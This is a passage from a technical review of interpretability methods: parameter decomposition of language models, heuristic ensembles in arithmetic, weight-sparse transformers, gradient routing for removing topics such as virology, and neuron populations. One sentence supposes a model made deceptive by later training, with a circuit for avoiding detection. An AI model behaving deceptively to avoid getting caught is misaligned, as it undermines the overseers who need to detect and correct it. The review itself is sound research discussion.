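Another query subcomponent looks more like a heuristic. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and it interacts mainly with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the three subcomponents detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The rules for "it" and "there" overlap, and the rule for "it" is crude because a verb can attend back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

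### Six subcomponents or 150

To study a whole circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at how the model, given "The princess lost", predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance scores for this prediction twice. The first time, they used random and adversarial masks. The second time, they used neither and kept the smallest set of subcomponents that produced "her".

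| Method | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with only these | With adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways that are easy to understand. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

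The main attention subcomponent in the gender pathway also matters in the full model, where ablating it changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". For "The prince lost", VPD found a different set of six subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with that set, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

Some of the 144 subcomponents outside the six also matter to the prediction. The six give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. They leave out the subcomponents that push towards other words, and therefore also the ones that suppress those words. An adversary can restore the first group without the second, and the probability of "her" then falls almost to zero. Pruning with random masks alone doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting circuit had 14 subcomponents and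 failed the adversarial test in the same way.

This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' doubts about circuits found without adversarial masks. But their own larger circuit is also incomplete, as the drop from 0.586 to 0.443 shows, and they explain only its strongest pathways.

The larger circuits for "princess" and "prince" share 95 subcomponents at the same positions. This is some evidence of reuse, but the model probably needs a few of the shared parts on nearly every input.

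### Rewriting the emoticons

A good decomposition should also let researchers change one behaviour without disturbing others. As a test, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that the letter "o" would follow the colon. The edit can't apply to every colon, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and to almost nothing else. They replaced the output vector *U* of one subcomponent with a vector that raises the logit of "o". They left its input vector *V* unchanged, so it still responded to the same contexts.

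The edit worked but had some side effects. To judge them, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They measured how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and on text in general.

| LoRA's training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
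|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA has fewer | The manual edit has fewer |
| 947 | LoRA has fewer | LoRA has fewer |

Ordinary training is therefore better when there are enough examples. The manual edit may be useful when examples are hard to get or when someone wants to know exactly what changed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons, so this task probably shows VPD at its best.

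Adding a behaviour is also easier than removing one. A single subcomponent that pushes strongly towards "o" can outweigh the other five, but removing the model's knowledge of emoticons would probably require altering all six.

### Ten heuristics that share the work

Nobody seems to have tried VPD on a known heuristic ensemble, but we can use VPD's losses to predict what it would do. The following example does this with invented numbers.

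Suppose ten heuristics each consist of a single subcomponent and add 1 to the right answer's logit. Other parts of the network give the strongest wrong answer a logit of 5.9, and we ignore all other answers.

| Heuristics left in place | Logit of right answer | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 98.4% |
| 9 | 9 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 28.9% |

If the decomposition only has to keep the right answer ranked first, six of the ten heuristics are enough. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and any two choices share at least two heuristics. Testing with adversarial masks doesn't rule out any of the 210, because restoring some of the other four heuristics only strengthens the right answer.

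VPD could also avoid choosing, by giving all ten heuristics an importance of 0.6. The worst masks would then leave 0.6 of each, for a logit of 6.0, which is just enough. Whether this is cheaper depends on the exponent *p* in the penalty, which falls from 2 to 0.4 during training:

| Importance scores | Penalty with *p* = 2 | Penalty with *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 1 for six, 0 for four | 6 | 6 |

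Early in training, VPD would tend to treat the ten heuristics alike. Later it would tend to pick six, with chance factors such as the random starting values determining which. The finished decomposition would show the other four as unneeded, although they contribute exactly as much as the six it picked.

However, VPD is normally trained to preserve all the output probabilities. Leaving out one heuristic lowers the right answer's probability from 98.4% to 95.7%, a divergence of about 0.011. The adversarial loss has a weight of 0.5 in the main run of Bushnaq and colleagues, so the omission would add nearly 0.006 to the total loss. Keeping a heuristic that is needed at 1% of positions adds only about 0.001 each time. VPD should therefore keep all ten. Its description would be correct and free of arbitrary choices, but it would list ten parts for one answer, and with real arithmetic heuristics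 it might list hundreds.

Even this result depends on how confident the model is. If the strongest wrong answer had a logit of 2.0 instead of 5.9, the right answer would have a probability of 99.97%, and losing a heuristic or two would hardly change it. With the same weights on the losses, dropping two heuristics would then lower VPD's total loss despite reducing accuracy. There are 45 ways to choose those two, so the decomposition would again be partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in circuit discovery, where circuits varied more when the objective only required them to favour the right name.

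The pronoun circuit has parts that suppress wrong answers, which the example leaves out. Suppose the wrong answer's 5.9 is a push of 8.0 minus a suppression of 2.1. Adversarial masks would remove the suppression unless VPD marks it as important. Even a description of the answer alone would then need either nine heuristics or six heuristics and the suppressing part. With many wrong answers and many parts that suppress them, six subcomponents can easily become 150.

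In one situation, VPD could describe the ensemble more briefly. If all ten heuristics sat in one MLP layer and had the same output vector *U*, their output weights would add up to a single rank-one matrix:

*UV*₁ᵀ + *UV*₂ᵀ + … + *UV*₁₀ᵀ = *U*(*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*₁₀)ᵀ

One subcomponent could then collect all ten votes, although the input weights that detect the ten patterns would stay separate. Arithmetic heuristics don't fit this case well. A rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for even results both support 158, but their output vectors differ because they support different sets of other numbers.

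### A hint of voting in the bracket circuit

One of the reported results does look like two parts voting. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the two MLP subcomponents that contribute most to this prediction, separately and together. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), makes the effects comparable:

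| Ablated | Probability of ">" | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | – |
| The one in the last layer | 0.158 | 1.9 |
| The one in the third layer | 0.243 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.046 | 3.2 |

The joint effect is almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for two independent votes. The parts aren't fully independent, though, because the one in the third layer also feeds into the last layer's MLP. With both removed, the model moves probability to other closing symbols such as ")", so other parts must supply the more general information that something needs closing. The full circuit for this prediction has 158 subcomponents, and most seem to deal with closing symbols of some kind. That is compatible with an ensemble, but a single prompt can't establish it.

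### Mechanisms that are active on most tokens

One objection to VPD is that it relies on each mechanism mattering on only a few tokens, but the most important circuits may matter on many. For example, a circuit that represents a deceptive character trying not to get caught might rarely be active on ordinary training text, yet it could be active much more often if later training made the model itself deceptive.

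VPD's developers reply that it can find mechanisms that are almost always active, citing the pair of subcomponents for attending to the previous token. They agree that it would have trouble if many circuits in the same layer were all active at every position. In theory, separating circuits that are often but not always active should lower the training loss, but they don't know whether training would find the right split.

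A short calculation shows why frequency matters. Suppose two circuits are active independently, each at a fraction *f* of positions. With the correct split, the model needs an average of 2*f* subcomponents per position. With a wrong split that mixes the circuits, it needs both subcomponents whenever either circuit is active.

| How often each circuit is active | Needed with the correct split | Needed with a mixed split | Saving |
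|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

If both circuits are always active, the saving disappears. The same is true of the 2-by-2 matrix from the previous section. Splitting it by column was better only because one input was active at a time. If both inputs were always active, with strengths that vary independently, the layer would always need two pieces, however we split the matrix.

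Arithmetic heuristics are probably rare in ordinary text, so their overall frequency isn't the problem. Whether VPD separates them depends on how often one applies without another. A rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for even results often apply separately, so VPD's penalty favors keeping them apart. If two rules applied to exactly the same sums, VPD could mix them without any penalty.

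### A graded scale of importance

In the example with ten equal heuristics, much of the trouble comes from forcing each importance score towards 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a limitation, because subcomponents affect the output to different degrees. They propose instead training a function that predicts a cut-off for each subcomponent, which is the level of accuracy at which it starts to matter. A single decomposition could then give a short, rough description of a computation or a long, accurate one, depending on how much error the reader accepts.

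This would suit an ensemble with unequal votes. Suppose the ten heuristics add 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 10 again. The strongest three add up to 6.0, which exceeds 5.9, so they would form the shortest description. The others would join in order of strength as the required accuracy rises. The order would be arbitrary only among heuristics of equal strength.

A graded scale can't put ten equal votes in a meaningful order. The most accurate result would give all ten the same cut-off, which would show that they are interchangeable. But all ten would then enter the description together, so no description of intermediate length would be possible.

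The current scores work as a crude scale of importance. Dropping every subcomponent with a score of 0.1 or less raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, while dropping those at 0.5 or less raises it to 3.02. But VPD's training isn't designed to make these intermediate scores meaningful.

### Larger models and arithmetic

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published work applying VPD to a larger language model or to arithmetic. Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work that used SPD on one layer of GPT-2 small but didn't test the result with adversarial masks.

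The follow-up experiments use the same 67-million-parameter model. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a hackathon project that trained only selected subcomponents. Results improved when the author switched to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Grouping them by how often they matter at the same time worked better than the gradient-based method, which Mayner had expected to work best.

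The 67-million-parameter model that VPD has decomposed is also a poor place to look for an arithmetic ensemble. Pythia-6.9B is about a hundred times larger, yet it failed most of the additions and subtractions that Nikankin and colleagues gave it. The evidence for arithmetic heuristics is strongest in Llama3-8B, which is about 120 times larger than the decomposed model.

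## Networks trained to have separable parts

Circuit searches and parameter decomposition both look for parts in a network after training. They can't show whether the parts overlap because the task requires it or because ordinary training doesn't favor keeping them separate. Some researchers have therefore encouraged separation during training, either by restricting the network's connections, which imposes structural modularity, or by restricting which weights can learn from which data, which imposes functional modularity.

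### Overlap without an obvious need for it

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on artificial skills. Each skill is to decide whether a particular set of three bits in the input contains an odd or even number of ones. Extra control bits select which skill to use. When several control bits are on, the network has to decide whether their sets contain an odd or even number of ones in total, so skills 0, 1 and 2 combine into a harder skill covering nine bits. Skills 3, 4 and 5 combine in the same way over nine other bits.

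The two combined skills depend on entirely different bits, so nothing obvious in the task requires a network to use the same neurons for both. Michaud and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first combined skill recoverable. Often, a little retraining also recovered part of the second, but in networks trained with some other random seeds, the same procedure removed it completely. Since the task was identical each time, this overlap seems to be an accident of training.

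They then trained the networks further on the first combined skill alone, with a penalty called group lasso:

total loss = loss on the wanted skill + λ × Σ √(sum of one neuron's squared weights)

The sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty for four weights of 1 is √4 = 2 if they are all on one neuron and 4 if they are on four different neurons. A penalty on the squared weights would be 4 in both cases. Group lasso therefore favours using few neurons, which is a structural constraint.

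After this training, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing the first skill, and they couldn't recover the second skill at any level of pruning. So the structural change also changed what the network could do. However, the training no longer included examples of the second skill, so nothing in it favored keeping that skill. The result is a narrower network rather than one with two separate modules.

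A clearer test of whether separating a network's parts also makes them specialise would keep all the tasks in the training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Golechha and colleagues that trained networks to form clusters with little interaction between them. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters didn't specialise more in particular tasks.

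Some overlap comes from the task. In a version with four skills of four bits each, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the single skills and their combination, and 27 learned the combination. When they trained 40 networks on the combination alone, none learned it. The networks probably compute an answer for each set of four bits and then combine the answers. If so, the combined skill depends on the simple ones, and removing those would break it.

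In a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, they tried to keep only the neurons needed for Python code. Removing random neurons and then retraining the model for a while worked about as well as removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python and retraining. This suggests the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that they could find with their fairly simple importance score. They didn't check what happened to the model's other skills.

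### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a much stricter structural constraint by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that level, a neuron that could read from 2,000 dimensions of the residual stream would keep two of those connections on average.

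A weight of zero can't carry interference, and *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about this work, gives the same reason for preferring weight sparsity to other ways of making circuits sparse.

To extract circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their search trains a mask, as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP do, but over nodes instead of edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search fixes nodes outside the circuit at their average activation. They set a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

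At any given level of task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model (one without the constraint) that predicted code equally well overall. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the full model severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits therefore pass the sufficiency test and half of the selective damage test, which also requires performance on other tasks to be preserved.

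The circuit for quotation marks is a chain like network A's, with no voting, and is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

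The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A second circuit, which closes nested lists, is less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. The structural constraint therefore produced functional separation on simple tasks, but less cleanly as the tasks became harder. In more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

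Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. Part of this gap comes from hardware and training methods that suit dense networks better, so it doesn't only reflect how useful overlap is. But when Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, the circuits shrank and the models predicted code less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. Overlap therefore seems to let a network of a given size do more, though it isn't necessary for these tasks.

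Ordinary models may also be easier to split into parts than this comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe an ordinary language model's computation as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

### Small circuits the full model may not use

The figure of 16 depends on the search for circuits. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

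One check used a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Another check used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits met the target loss. Many of those 77 were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender, so they must have relied on the second name.

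Drori attributes part of this problem to the way a transformer rescales its residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits. This rescaling could make an ensemble of ten heuristics look like a circuit of two. Suppose a circuit keeps only two of network B's ten votes. Their total is 1.0 instead of 5.0, but if the rest of the stream has also shrunk to a fifth of its size, the rescaling multiplies everything by five and restores the logit to 5.0. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling isn't the whole problem.

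These results don't apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set ablated nodes to zero, whereas they set them to an average. Drori also blames the search rather than the sparse training. A comment under the post recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes, as parameter decomposition does. It is still unknown whether sparse models would have smaller circuits under that test.

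### What single weights are for

Studying weights without choosing a task avoids the search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested when single nonzero weights in MLP layers matter. They set each weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for the contexts at those positions, each as a Python function.

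To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − original loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − original loss)

They calculated the same quantity with the weight on everywhere except where the rule applies, and called it the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only where the rule applies, the increase is 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight on everywhere else, the increase is 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8. Rules that apply at more than half of all positions don't count, because a rule that always applies would have a perfect recovery.

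Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best rule on new text. The strictest test used ten separate samples and required an average score that was both high and clearly better than chance. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
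| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Their abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, close to the results of the test on one new sample. The strictest test gives lower figures but a wider gap between sparse and dense models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The rate is about six times higher in the sparse model of that pair.

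The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most rules just check for particular tokens, so they would miss a weight that responds to something more abstract.

Even so, the rules show that sparsely trained models still use heuristics. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, whose separate descriptions include rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs, and others lower it on verbs such as "thought". These neurons combine many small rules, but one can now see which input weights each rule comes from.

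### Choosing which data change which weights

Gradient routing imposes functional modularity directly. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is

change in weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

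With a mask of 0, the example can't change the weight, although the weight still helps to compute the output.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of a 32-number code and 5 to 9 to the second half, with a penalty that kept the codes small. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but not the others. An autoencoder trained on only five of the digits produced codes that also worked for the other five, so leaving data out would not have achieved this separation.

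The method can also affect unlabelled data, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a language model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, but the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a variant to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

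The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to regain its knowledge of biology, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related fields. A model made to unlearn biology by a standard method applied after training needed only 50. Training the model to have separable parts took about 5% more compute for the same performance on general topics.

They measured absorption in a separate test, using English and Spanish stories and trying to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. So less than 1% of the unlabelled text had an effect outside the reserved weights. This share fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

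Roland and colleagues extended the method to several topics and larger models in July 2026. They added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A layer's output is

output = core MLP + Σ *mᵢ* × module *i*

where *mᵢ* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trained the rest of the model half the time. One training run gives 16 combinations of topics, and switching on several modules at once didn't hurt performance.

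They measured knowledge of a topic as the share of training compute recovered, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data. With half the labels missing, the share was 0.60 after removing a module and 0.85 after filtering, which has to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text. Even perfect removal would leave the share well above zero, because general text also helps a model predict virology papers. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on removed topics fell further below normal as size increased, while performance on retained topics stayed close to normal.

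These modules do well on selective damage but aren't sufficient in isolation, since each one only adds to what the core computes. Training them to be separable didn't produce structural modularity either. Each module has its own weights by design, but it reads from and writes to the same residual stream as the rest of the network, and nothing limits how tangled its internal computation can be.

Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps with a useful one. Addition and subtraction would be a difficult case. One could route them to different modules, but each module would probably have to either learn its own copy of the rules both operators use or leave those rules in the core, where ablating a module wouldn't remove them.

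### Whether a separable model explains an ordinary one

A model trained to be separable may compute its answers differently from the model researchers wanted to understand. This matters little for gradient routing, where people would use the separable model itself, but it is a serious problem for weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues don't expect to match the efficiency of dense models.

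Their first reply uses the circuit for nested lists, which estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But a dense model that averaged the output of many weak bracket detectors would make it too, so the shared mistake doesn't show that the sparse and dense models use similar circuits.

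Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. During training, a run that switches from one model to the other partway through must still predict what the dense model would. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark. A similar change for the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

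This is better evidence because it involves the internals of both models. It shows that the dense model has the same information in a usable form at that layer, but it doesn't show that the model obtained it by the same steps. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They hope to find patterns in sparse models that also occur in larger dense ones, or to build bridges for one narrow and important behaviour at a time.

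The objection is especially strong for arithmetic. A network with only a few connections per neuron might not have room for hundreds of overlapping rules, and training could push it towards a compact procedure that Llama3-8B doesn't use. A bridge between the sparse and dense models could help test this. If changing one rule in the sparse model shifted the dense model towards exactly the answers that fit the rule, the two would probably share that heuristic.

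## Defining a module as a population of heuristics

Training can give a network separable parts, but nobody trained Llama3-8B that way. For an ordinary model like this, one can change the definition of a module without changing the weights. Single arithmetic heuristics did badly on most of the four tests, while the arithmetic neurons as a whole did much better. So perhaps a module should be a population, meaning a set of heuristics that count as one part because of what they compute together.

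### What makes a set of heuristics a population

The definition needs a variable, which is a quantity that an algorithm for the task would keep track of, such as the last digit of a sum. The population for a variable *Z* consists of the heuristics that help the network get *Z* right, and each one belongs to it to some degree:

membership of heuristic *i* = (loss of support for the right *Z* without *i*) / (loss of support without any of the heuristics)

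Support could be how much higher, on average, the logits are for answers with the right value of *Z* than for other answers. If ablating all the heuristics lowers support by 3.0 and ablating one of them lowers it by 0.6, that heuristic has a membership of 0.2.

A heuristic can belong to several populations. In the table for "226 − 68 =", the three rules for rough size and the three for the last digit would form two populations. A rule for results from 155 to 159 would belong to both, because it favours the correct tens digit and last digits from 5 to 9.

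The details of single heuristics often seem arbitrary, although their joint result doesn't. The best argument for this definition is that it leaves those details out. In the toy network trained with L⁴ loss, an artificial set of codewords worked about as well as the learned one. The labels on arithmetic neurons change between equations and word problems, although a shared core of neurons performs much of the computation in both.

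In a related philosophical argument, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) calls a language model polyphonic because its outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. The paper also warns against the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", which is finding a simple heuristic behind an answer and concluding that no sound procedure produced it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate of 36 + 59 is unreliable on its own but is part of a sound procedure.

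They want to say when people should trust a model's output. This requires a sound combination of mechanisms that the input activates correctly and that controls the output. The combination doesn't have to be separable from the rest of the network. So their argument supports using populations as units of description, but it doesn't show that these populations are modules.

### Precedents in biology

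Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their interchangeable circuits to degeneracy in biology, citing a 2001 paper by Edelman and Gally. Biologists call elements degenerate if they differ in structure but can perform the same function, as when several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Degenerate elements can also do different things from one another in other circumstances, which redundant elements can't, because redundancy in this usage means having identical copies.

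The comparison fits alternative subsets of an ensemble, such as the different sets of seven votes in network B, better than it fits single heuristics. It also gives a reason for caution about ablation, because an organism that loses one of several degenerate elements may show no visible effect even though the element was working before.

Neuroscience has a closer precedent in the population doctrine, the view that populations of neurons, rather than single neurons, are the brain's basic units of computation. In the standard example, a neuron in the motor cortex is active during many arm movements but most active for one preferred direction. If researchers add up the neurons' preferred directions, weighting each by its neuron's activity, the total points roughly where the arm will go. This doesn't show that the rest of the brain extracts the direction the same way, and the same limit applies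 to decoding information from a neural network's activations.

### Any set of neurons could be a population

The obvious objection is that this definition lets any set of neurons count as a module. Two hundred neurons have about 10⁶⁰ subsets, and for any subset, one can define a variable as "whatever these neurons compute". Requiring a sensible variable doesn't help much. By a loose enough standard, the neurons in the random, untrained layer that Hänni and colleagues analysed are a population for the AND of every pair of features, although the network never uses those values.

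A usable definition therefore needs further restrictions. Researchers should state the variable before they choose the members, and they should show that later parts of the network use that variable. A random set of the same size should fail the test that the population passes. The several methods researchers have tried for finding such groups meet these restrictions to different degrees.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

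Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents that doesn't require anyone to choose a variable. It treats grouping as a compression problem, in which the best grouping gives the shortest description of what the model needs on each input. With *k* groups, the length of the description is

cost = Σ *sᵢ* × (log₂ *k* + α*rᵢ*)

The sum runs over the groups. *sᵢ* is the number of positions where the model needs at least one member of group *i*, and *rᵢ* is the number of subcomponents in the group. Naming one of *k* groups takes log₂ *k* bits. The other term accounts for writing out the group's contents, and α sets its weight. Larger groups require fewer names but make the reader look at subcomponents that the input may not need.

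The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It then merges pairs until only one group is left, usually choosing among the five or so merges that give the lowest value of the objective function. It returns the grouping at the point where merging stopped lowering that value.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 2. Two single subcomponents are each needed at 100 positions. If they are kept separate, they take 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400 bits.

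| Positions where the model needs both | Cost of the merged group | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 × 14 = 1,540 | Merged |
| 50 | 150 × 14 = 2,100 | Merged |
| 10 | 190 × 14 = 2,660 | Separate |
| 0 | 200 × 14 = 2,800 | Separate |

(Merging also leaves one group fewer to number. If all the groups were equally active, this would save about 144 bits, which doesn't change any of these outcomes.)

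The last row is a problem for heuristics. A rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results from 181 to 210 never apply to the same sum, so the method has no direct basis for grouping them, even though both belong to the population for the size of the result. The method groups parts that the model uses at the same time, and these aren't necessarily parts that compute the same variable. It also puts each subcomponent in exactly one group, so it can't represent partial or double membership.

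If populations were the real units and their members were arbitrary, groups should match between repeated decompositions much better than single subcomponents do. In the 67-million-parameter model, the average similarity to the best match was 0.32 for larger components and 0.28 for single rank-one subcomponents. The small improvement counts against this view but isn't decisive, because the similarity measure compares weights, and two groups could compute the same variable with different weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping them, and rarely grouped them.

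### Groups of neurons for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues started instead from variables, which were the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result. They looked for neurons whose activations depend on the calculation at one digit position. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units place. A neuron that responds similarly to these three sums but differently to sums with other units digits is a candidate for the units group. They ranked neurons with the Fisher score, which is high when activations differ a lot between such classes of sums and little within each class.

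They then swapped activations between prompts. The model computes 347 + 231 = 578, but its units group receives the activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

These are the results for addition in Llama 3 8B. The last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from its results. It gives the probability that moved to numbers other than the eight possible combinations of old and new digits.

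| Group swapped | Intended number became the answer | Gain in its probability | Probability moved to unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 31 points | 30 points |
| Tens | 33% | 23 points | 26 points |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 46 points | 25 points |

Of the eight combinations, the intended one gained by far the most probability, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the groups work independently. But when they swapped the units or tens group, about as much probability went to unrelated numbers as to the intended combination. The swap therefore seems to disturb more than a single digit.

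The groups are also very large. For addition in this model, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, so it is especially important to compare each group with a random one of equal size. The table also uses whichever Fisher score threshold worked best for each group, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

The prompts in these experiments also never required carrying, so each digit of the result depended only on the two digits in its column. Baeumel and colleagues report separately that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. Independence should still be hardest to maintain in those sums, because the tens group then needs information about the units.

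Two reasonable ways of ranking neurons give very different populations. Baeumel and colleagues ranked neurons by Fisher score, which depends on what their activations distinguish. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, the overlap between addition and subtraction was 9% to 20%, depending on the digit, compared with under 1% expected by chance. Nikankin and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, and their figures imply that the two operators share about 70% of their neurons.

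### Many periodic neurons, one procedure

Small networks trained on modular addition are the clearest case of many simple neurons carrying out one describable procedure. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute (*a* + *b*) mod *n* for many values of *n*.

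Most neurons in these networks respond to *a* and *b* in waves. A neuron with frequency *f* goes through *f* full waves as its input goes once around the clock. It pushes towards a band of answers, which usually includes many wrong ones. Neurons with the same frequency form a population, and together they add roughly this amount to the logit of answer *k*:
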